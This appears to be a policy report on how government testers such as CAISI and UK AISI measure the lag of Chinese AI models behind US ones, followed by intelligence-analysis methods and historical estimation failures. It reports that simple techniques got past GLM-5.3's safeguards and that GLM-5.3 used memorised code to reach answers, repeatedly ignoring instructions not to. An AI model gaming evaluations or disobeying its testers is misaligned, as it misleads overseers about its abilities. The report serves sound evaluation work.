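Once a foreign developer has published a model, an agency can test it directly instead of inferring its ability from chips and papers. Developers also publish scores, but they choose which benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to report. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro, its model of April 2026, V4 Pro looked about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing office, committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and put V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

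### How a government sets up a test

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the office downloads open-weight models from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls. If it used the developer's paid service instead, the developer could see the questions and might answer them with a different version of the model. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

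The tasks should resemble work that matters for security. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must build the most powerful attack it can and earns credit for each of 16 signs of growing control. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

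A test should also draw out the best a model can do. CAISI uses the developer's recommended settings, gives each model a program for using tools, and sets the same token limit for every model on a given benchmark. For the strongest American models, it tests versions without the external filters that block dangerous requests, because a blocked answer would count as a failure.

To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

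p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The testers calculate the lag by finding an older American model of similar ability and counting the months between the two releases.

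### What the 2026 tests found

V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. V4 Pro was also cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, CAISI had found that they cost more and performed worse than American models.

In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four. CAISI had tested V4 Pro on abstract puzzles but left such puzzles out of the GLM-5.2 assessment, so the shorter overall lag does not show that China gained two months between the models. V4 Pro scored 46 percent on the puzzles, against 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

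UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the same two Chinese models. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The institute puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range understates V4 Pro's lag in the network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in hacking. The British and American testers both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and that result is more credible because they used largely different tasks.

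The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

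Moonshot's own results gave a different impression. According to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Both sets of results can be accurate, since Moonshot chose its own benchmarks and the institutes tested only hacking.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed by September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI as calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. This matters a great deal for judging what criminals could do with the model, but less for judging what the Chinese state could do, since it could presumably obtain a version without safeguards.

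### Why one rival can be three months behind or nine

Researchers outside government publish lag figures too. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured the lag with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and calculated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. The most recent figures are longer. They come from an October Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a late-November Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

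| Source, 2026 | Models judged | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best open-weight models since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |
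| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking version of Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | Chinese models in general | Journalist's projection | Up to 9 months |

Some of these differences arise because the studies compared different groups of models. Edwards and Emberson compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

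The estimated lag also depends on the rule for matching models. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores between GPT-5, which was eight months older, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Both gaps are longer than the four-month average. Edwards and Emberson also put the average gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to achieve. A gap in points therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of months.

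Percentages can mislead even more. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind, as reported in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. He was comparing scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Seven weeks later the leading Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading American one 65, a gap of 28 percent. The American lead had probably grown in that time, but most of the difference between the two percentages must come from the choice of test, because strong models all get similar scores near the top of an easy one.

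Each of these lags measures how long ago American developers had the ability the rival has now. A rival four months behind may need much longer than four months to reach today's frontier. UK AISI makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. It does not take the narrower gap to mean that open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

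Estimates of the lag also lose their qualifications when others repeat them. Barry's estimate of six to seven months applies to hacking, but Tom's Hardware repeats it as a gap "in intelligence". The site's own estimate of nine months is a projection that assumes tighter controls on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers further.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model may have seen the test questions or answers in its training text. The security company Irregular found a clear case when it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen many of the original programs in training and could compare the altered code with them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code played a part in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some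 of those runs, the memorised code only supported a finding that the model had already reached, so the share of successes that depended on it is lower. Cutting off internet access would not have helped, because the code was in the model's parameters. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Irregular has seen American models use remembered code as well.

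Developers can also raise a score without a leak. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data aimed at benchmarks where they trail. A model trained this way improves at that kind of task, but the score is no longer a good guide to its ability on other tasks.

Private tests are the usual remedy. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 44 and 78. Part of the wider gap on PortBench could arise because it is harder and separates strong models better. However, *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of many public and private benchmarks, found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair.

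### Weak prompts, small budgets

Testers can also make a model look weaker than it is. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified the format of the answer. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. People who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies. *How far behind are open models* warns that the measured gap will be too large if those companies run the models badly. CAISI avoids this by hosting the models itself.

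The token budget can change a test's result more than the prompt does. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that measured the length of hacking task, in a human expert's working time, at which a model fails half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, this was 3.1 hours. It rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers let the model retry the tasks it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens. Some of that increase must come from the extra attempt. But an intelligence service attacking a valuable target would also try again, and could use a larger budget than most testers.

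A test overstates a rival's ability if the model was exposed to the questions beforehand, and understates it if the testers prompt the model poorly. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Dangerous skills inside a modest average

An overall score can hide exceptional skill in one field. Suppose the score is a simple average of five fields, and a rival's odds of success on hacking tasks rise tenfold while its other four scores stay the same. Its hacking score rises by 400 points, but its overall score rises by only 80. CAISI's figures imply that the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the rival's overall lag would shrink by only about six weeks. Testers can avoid hiding such gains by reporting each field separately, as CAISI did for hacking with GLM-5.2.

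Averages within a single test have the same weakness. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate held, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of completing it at least once. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

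Even so, succeeding in The Last Ones is easier than attacking a real company. The simulated network contains a deliberate route to the target and has no defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more realistic result from October. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the fixes had not yet reached users, an ordinary user would have been exposed to those attacks.

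Other uses of AI are harder to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company staff at the US Capitol, where participants called benchmark-driven definitions of AI poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred thresholds such as whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. These are closer to what a government worries about, but the report provides no tests for them. Testing whether a model can automate research would require giving it months of real research and comparing its results with those of human researchers. An agency will probably have to keep using benchmarks as partial evidence while it develops longer trials.

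### Models that outsiders cannot test

The official results above cover only models that a developer had released or was about to release. The main gap is models that a laboratory has trained and kept to itself. In April 2025 Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed to a House subcommittee that the government set up a team to predict what such models can do. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025) says the team would work from "weights, research, code, or indirect capability signals". It would also interpret foreign chip specifications and manufacturing disclosures, and combine what the intelligence agencies and the leading American developers know. It would forecast the consequences for national security, especially in hacking and biology, and advise on technical questions such as where to set export limits.

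Fist wanted people who had worked on the largest models, and noted that the median age of federal scientists and engineers was over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. He suggested housing the team at NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI. The government has since built up much of the testing capacity he wanted, but has published little about any work to predict the abilities of unreleased models.

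His four kinds of evidence differ in value. An agency is unlikely to have the weights of an unreleased model unless it has stolen them, but it can test earlier models in the series. Research papers show which methods a laboratory has mastered, but usually months late. Code can be more timely, because developers sometimes add support for a new model to public software before they announce it, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 in 2025. Such code can reveal the model's design but not how well it performs. Indirect signals include anonymous trials. Before OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it offered the model on a public service as Quasar Alpha, where anyone could test it.

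A laboratory's earlier models can help forecast how capable its next one will be. On Epoch AI's index, Z.ai's models scored 144.6 in December 2025, 146.6 in February and 149.9 in early April. At the same pace, a model released in mid-June would score about 153.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7 on Epoch's index. The agreement is partly luck, since each score is uncertain by several points and CAISI used other tests. The method also assumes steady progress, so it would miss a sudden improvement that the laboratory kept secret, which is the case that worries governments most.

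### Could China be hiding stronger models?

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks Americans are too sure of their lead over China. "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," he said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. He called it arrogant and foolish to assume otherwise. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to develop a competitive frontier model.

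Stamos claims only that China could have a secret model ahead of its published ones, and he is plainly right, but that hidden lead might have to be large for China to draw level. Suppose the best published Chinese model is seven months behind the best published American one, and American laboratories hold unreleased models two months ahead of their published ones. A Chinese laboratory would then need a secret model nine months ahead of anything China had published to match the American ones. A secret model three months ahead is much easier to believe in, but it would still leave China six months behind.

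Several facts count against a gap as large as nine months. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, and Qian notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The companies compete for customers, so a laboratory that kept a far better model to itself would give up revenue. In late 2025 Anthropic also disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for most of the work. The group would have had less reason to leave records with an American company if it had an equally good private model. This is only modest evidence, because it dates from 2025 and the group may not have had access to China's best models.

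A release far above its developer's previous trend would support Stamos, especially if papers or staff showed that the work had finished long before. An attack that required a skill no available model has would also support him, once investigators had ruled out skilled people working by hand. If a large cluster ran for months and no model appeared, that would be worth investigating too, although failed training runs and customer traffic can look the same from outside.

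Delays and closed releases are more ambiguous. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A laboratory hiding a strong model might give the same excuse, but the United States had recently tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which independently supports the reported shortage. Alibaba, long known for publishing its Qwen models, offers the larger Qwen 4 only through its own service. Foreign testers can still send it questions, but they can't run it privately or examine its parameters. If other Chinese developers do the same, governments will know less about Chinese models even if no developer is hiding anything.

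On this evidence, a hidden Chinese model at or beyond the American frontier looks unlikely, but testing published models can't rule it out.

### Testing a network one release at a time

Testing models one at a time works best when the rival is a single laboratory. In the constructed example, the forty teams publish improved versions of the same open-weight model, and a tester who ranks those versions individually could badly underestimate what they can do together.

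Suppose an attack has three stages and the original model has a 50 percent chance at each. It completes the attack 12.5 percent of the time. Three teams each publish a version that raises one stage to 90 percent and leaves the others unchanged. Tested alone, every version succeeds

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5 percent

of the time. A program that hands each stage to the right version succeeds

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 percent

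of the time. The calculation assumes that the handovers work perfectly, which they often won't, but the best single score is clearly a poor guide to the combination.

The agency can build such combinations itself, because the published versions are available to everyone. Forty versions make 780 pairs. At UK AISI's price for GLM-5.2, ten runs of the simulated network for each pair would cost about $360,000, if a pair used no more tokens than one model. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test in full, so testers would have to choose those that a capable attacker would try. They can do this without knowing who belongs to the network of developers, so testing is useful even when the agency's map of the teams is poor.

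Testing would still miss any version that a team had kept back, and any unpublished program that made the versions work together well. Modified versions need testing too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai had trained it, with its built-in refusals intact, but any of the forty teams could remove them. Keeping up would also be difficult. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model did. If each team published a new version every two months, about fifteen would appear in that time.

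## Turning the evidence into an estimate

An analyst who has counted chips, traced links and tested models has three sets of findings about different things, but a minister who asks whether the rival is close to a frontier model wants one answer. The analyst therefore has to work out what each finding implies, attach a probability to the conclusion and explain what would change it.

### Competing hypotheses

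Most people start with the explanation they think is most likely and check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, because most evidence is compatible with several explanations. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which is based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, contains the best-known remedy for this problem.

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the work into eight steps. Analysts with different backgrounds list every explanation they can think of, then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't. Both lists go into a matrix, with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst works along each row, judging how well the item fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help her choose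 between them, just as a high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. She deletes such items, rewords the hypotheses if necessary, and reads down the columns looking for evidence against each one. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first, even if another has more in its favour. She then checks whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong or planted. Her report gives the likelihood of every hypothesis and names future events that would change the estimate.

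An analyst can fill the matrix with probabilities instead of plus and minus signs by estimating how likely she would be to see each piece of evidence if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose the agency in the constructed example has discovered the forty teams. It starts with a 60 percent chance that the teams have little to do with each other, a 35 percent chance that they are an open community and a 5 percent chance that a ministry secretly directs them. All the figures are invented.

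| Evidence | If unconnected | If an open community | If secretly directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: no site has 10,000 chips | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Links: two teams have the same unpublished code | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tests: the published models do far better in combination | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The analyst multiplies each starting probability by the figures in its column and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. She gets 5 percent for unconnected teams, 86 percent for an open community and 9 percent for secret direction. The hardware evidence doesn't affect these percentages, because all three explanations predict it equally well.

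The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the models combine well because the teams share code, the analyst has counted nearly the same evidence twice. Without the test result, the estimates would be 15, 70 and 15 percent. She should therefore report that an open community is the most likely explanation and that the exact figure depends on how much the two findings overlap.

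She can also say in advance what evidence would change her mind. Suppose she learned that the teams' grants had a common, unexplained origin, and judged this 25 times as likely under secret direction as under either alternative. Her probability of secret direction would rise from 9 to 72 percent. Numbers are also clearer to the reader, since "probably" can mean anything from 55 to 85 percent, according to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

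### What happened when researchers tested the method

The United States made structured techniques of this kind compulsory in intelligence work in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, although hardly anyone had tested them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, ran one of the few controlled experiments on working analysts. They randomly divided fifty British analysts into two groups, trained one in Heuer's method and let the other work as it liked. The analysts read about a person from a fictional region with four tribes and had to estimate the probability that this person belonged to each. They knew each tribe's size and how common twelve traits were among its members, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

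The trained analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33. The trained analysts were much better at recognising which traits were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Probabilities for the four tribes should add up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 177 in the trained group and 154 in the other.

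Mandel and colleagues blame part of this on the rule of counting only the evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose four items fit hypothesis A very well and one contradicts it strongly. Hypothesis B fits one item slightly, is neutral on three and is slightly contradicted by one. The rule ranks B first, although most people would want to consider the four items in A's favour. Heuer, however, treated the count only as a rough ranking, which the analyst should correct by judgement. The method also has no step that makes analysts consider how common each possibility was beforehand. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) re-examined the same experiment and found that the trained analysts were less likely to use the sizes of the tribes.

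The experiment was only a partial test of the method. The analysts averaged 14 months' experience, and the puzzle supplied the hypotheses and ruled out deception. A real analyst has to think of the hypotheses herself, and the method may help most with that. Most of the untrained group also drew up a matrix without being told to, so the two groups' approaches differed less than the researchers had intended. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence, and again found no advantage for the method.

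Simple arithmetic worked better. When Mandel and colleagues rescaled each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged all fifty, the error fell by 61 percent. Some of that gain is mechanical, because averaging also reduced the error of random answers, but it improved the ranking of the tribes only for the real analysts' answers. Averaging the answers of just a few analysts gave most of the improvement. An agency could therefore ask three or four analysts for separate probabilities before they meet, with little extra effort. The matrix is still useful as a record of the reasoning, which colleagues can challenge line by line. However, averaging can't help if every analyst has left the right hypothesis off the list.

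### Silence as evidence

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, after US agencies had reported no sign of an imminent test. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses the case to distinguish an unproven hypothesis, for which there is no evidence, from a disproved one, which the evidence contradicts. An analyst about to write "there is no evidence that" should ask whether she could expect to see any if the hypothesis were true. India had a motive to hide its preparations, so seeing none was weak evidence that it had no plans to test.

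Suppose the agency in the constructed example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival country has an undeclared effort near the frontier. The agency's alarm, which has a threshold of 10,000 chips at a site, then does not go off for a year. If there is no such effort, the probability of a year without an alarm is 0.95, because ordinary sites occasionally cause a false alarm. If there is an effort at one large site, the probability is only 0.1. If the effort is a network of small teams, it is 0.8, because the alarm would go off only if some of them did something conspicuous, such as renting a big cluster.

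If the agency assumes that any effort would be at one large site, the probability that one exists falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3 percent.

If it assumes that any effort would be a network, the probability falls only to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent.

An agency that designed its alarm for large sites and forgot about networks would report 3 percent when it should report 17. In practice, the agency wouldn't know which form an effort would take. If it splits the initial 20 percent equally between the two, a year without an alarm reduces these to about 1 percent for a large site and 9 percent for a network. The total has halved, and nearly all of the remainder is the chance of a network, which the alarm was not designed to detect.

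More years of silence may not lower the estimate much. If each year were an independent test, ten silent years would reduce the 17 percent figure to about 4. But if the alarm misses the network because every team is below the threshold, it will miss it for the same reason each year, and the estimate should still be close to 17 percent after ten years. In that case, a better search would lower the estimate more than waiting would. If following links between teams cut the chance of missing a network from 0.8 to 0.4 without adding false alarms, a single silent year would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 10.

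The starting probability affects the estimate more than any of this. Forty small teams would struggle to combine their chips for one large training run, so an agency has a reason to start well below 20 percent for a network. An agency that started at 2 percent would be at 1.7 percent after a year with no alarm. Two analysts could agree about the alarm and still disagree tenfold about the network, so an estimate needs to include its starting probability and the reasons for it.

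### Assumptions that nobody examines

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared the American failure to foresee Iran's revolution with the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002. In August 1978, five months before the Shah fled, a CIA assessment said that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. Jervis found that analysts had expected the Shah to use force if his rule were in serious danger. When he held back, they concluded that the danger was not serious, so hardly anything short of his fall could have shown them that they were wrong.

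An AI analyst could make the same mistake by assuming that any Chinese laboratory with a frontier model would release it to win customers. She would then take each month without a release as evidence that no such model existed, even if a laboratory was keeping one secret. Commercial pressure is evidence against a hidden model, but she should write down that she is assuming it would lead to a release, and note what would contradict that assumption.

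In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had at least 100 and possibly 500 tonnes of chemical agents. They also judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme.

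According to Jervis, analysts reached the estimate more because it was plausible than because of any particular report. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years and endured severe sanctions, and it was hard to see why he would do so if he had nothing to hide. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to learn how weak Iraq was. Analysts read ambiguous evidence, such as a purchase of aluminium tubes, in light of what they already believed, and they attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraqi skill at concealment.

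UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections by the following March without finding a stockpile. The American agencies did not change their conclusion. If the inspectors had a one-in-five chance of missing real stockpiles, an estimate of 90 percent should have fallen to 64 percent. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to keep deception among their hypotheses until someone disproves it, or at least until a systematic search finds no evidence of it. The agencies had done too little to investigate the silence in India, but in Iraq they ignored the results of a thorough search. A theory about hidden AI networks could become as hard to refute as the one about Iraq if its supporters treated every failed search as proof of good concealment.

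Jervis thought better methods would have made the Iraq estimate less certain but would not have reversed it. The added uncertainty might have mattered to anyone in government who was undecided.

Strong assumptions can also survive direct warnings. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks in 1976 and found that whenever reports of enemy preparations conflicted with a general belief about the enemy, the belief prevailed. In 1973, for example, Israeli analysts believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power. More information does not reliably correct such assumptions. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight experienced racing handicappers between 5 and 40 facts about each horse. Their predictions were no more accurate on average with 40 facts than with 5, but they became steadily more confident. An analyst who reads another hundred papers from a laboratory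 she already understands may also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Mirror-imaging

Analysts sometimes fill a gap in their knowledge by asking what they would do in the rival's place, which specialists call mirror-imaging. In 1977 US agencies saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful. South Africa later built six bombs, as it admitted in 1993. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, analysts had assumed that the threat of US sanctions would deter its new government. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the inquiry into the failure to predict the tests, called this an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

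An American analyst is most likely to assume that China has the same AI goals as Silicon Valley. Participants in the Capitol meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists warned against picturing a symmetric race to AGI. They pointed to China's AI Plus strategy, which favours wide adoption over frontier breakthroughs and aims for AI to be used across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. They also thought that companies, more than governments, were setting the pace of competition in both countries.

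Suppose a Chinese province opens a data centre with 15,000 chips. An analyst who assumes a race to AGI will suspect a training run, while one who has read the AI Plus strategy will suspect a service for local industry. The chip count fits both. Electricity use might help distinguish them, because a long training run draws heavy power day and night, while a service for office workers is busiest in working hours. But the operator could fill the quiet hours with training, so the pattern would not be conclusive.

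Mirror-imaging can also make a rival look weaker, as it did with Iraq before 1991, when analysts overlooked a method that the United States had given up. It is also unsafe to assume that Chinese developers must think differently from American ones, since many of them read the same papers and compete on the same benchmarks. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of Heuer's book, accepts that analysts need assumptions about what another country sees as its interest, but asks them to state those assumptions and check whether different ones would change the conclusion. For the province, analysts would therefore report two probabilities of a training run, one for each reading of Chinese policy.

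### Wrong in both directions

The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to the United States had good reason to think Germany was ahead. In 1942, however, the German army decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the remaining work was mostly modest research on reactors. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme, but American officials wanted firmer proof. They got it in November 1944, when a team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg.

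Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Her example is that the project went ahead with its first test despite a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Fear of Germany doesn't explain that decision well, because Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test took place in July. It better explains why the United States began the project and hurried it through the early years.

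American estimates of the Soviet programme were wrong in the opposite direction. In July 1949 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave the old dates, although an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the test on 3 September. One reason was that analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, but it had obtained more from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its spies had also obtained the design of an American bomb. An analyst who calculates a limit on Chinese AI from legal chip imports, and forgets smuggling, rented chips and distillation, would make a very similar mistake.

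The missile gap was another overestimate. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which suggested that it would soon have many long-range missiles. In February 1960 the US national estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, after analysts had studied photographs from the new Corona satellites, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead.

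The air force gave some of the highest figures for Soviet missiles, and it also wanted more missiles of its own. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a similar risk in a government AI project, whose builders would gain from exaggerating the foreign threat. She wants them kept strictly separate from the people who track foreign progress. This is sensible, but it would exclude people who have recently managed a training run, and they are often the best judges of a foreign one. An agency could consult them on technical questions and leave the final probability to analysts who have nothing to gain from it.

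The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* cautions that critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done. The estimate that the Soviet bomb would probably come in 1953 was not absurd on the evidence available. The error was to call mid-1950 the earliest possible date when the agency knew so little about Soviet uranium. An embarrassing error can push the next estimate too far the other way. After the missile gap, American estimates in the later 1960s repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

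### Do Western observers overestimate Chinese AI?

Hastings-Woodhouse says there is evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. Her example is the panic in January 2025 over DeepSeek's R1 model, when commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and US technology shares plunged. Later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and the headline training cost is in dispute. For the point about trends, she cites an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for stricter export controls. He was well placed to know the trends but had an interest in making R1 look unremarkable.

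The episode is mixed evidence for her claim. Observers may have overrated DeepSeek after the release, but they were surprised partly because they had underrated it before. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years, but R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, which it resembled. Estimates of chip smuggling have also tended to rise, which suggests the early ones were too low.

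There are better examples of overestimation. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had in effect already won the AI contest. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen months later, and American developers have had the strongest models for most of the time since. But Chaillan was also talking about the next 15 to 20 years, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. Qian's argument that Americans overrate Chinese AI also supports Hastings-Woodhouse, though it is about public debate.

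A fair test of whether Western observers usually overestimate Chinese AI would require collecting their dated predictions, including forgotten ones, and comparing each with what happened. Without such a test, the claim is plausible for some politicians and commentators but unproven for analysts. An agency that routinely lowered its estimates to correct for this supposed bias might make them worse.

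### How an estimate ages

An estimate that was right when an analyst wrote it can mislead an official who reads it later. One common measure of AI progress, used in the hacking tests, is the length of task that a model succeeds at in half its attempts. If that length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

Suppose an assessment puts a rival seven months behind the leader and describes what the rival's models can do. A year later the lag is still seven months, but the rival's models can handle tasks eight times as long as those in the assessment, and about 2.4 times as long as the leader's models could handle when it was written. An official who relies on the description will badly underestimate the rival. In a yearly publication such as the Annual Threat Assessment, the age of the evidence can easily exceed the reported lag.

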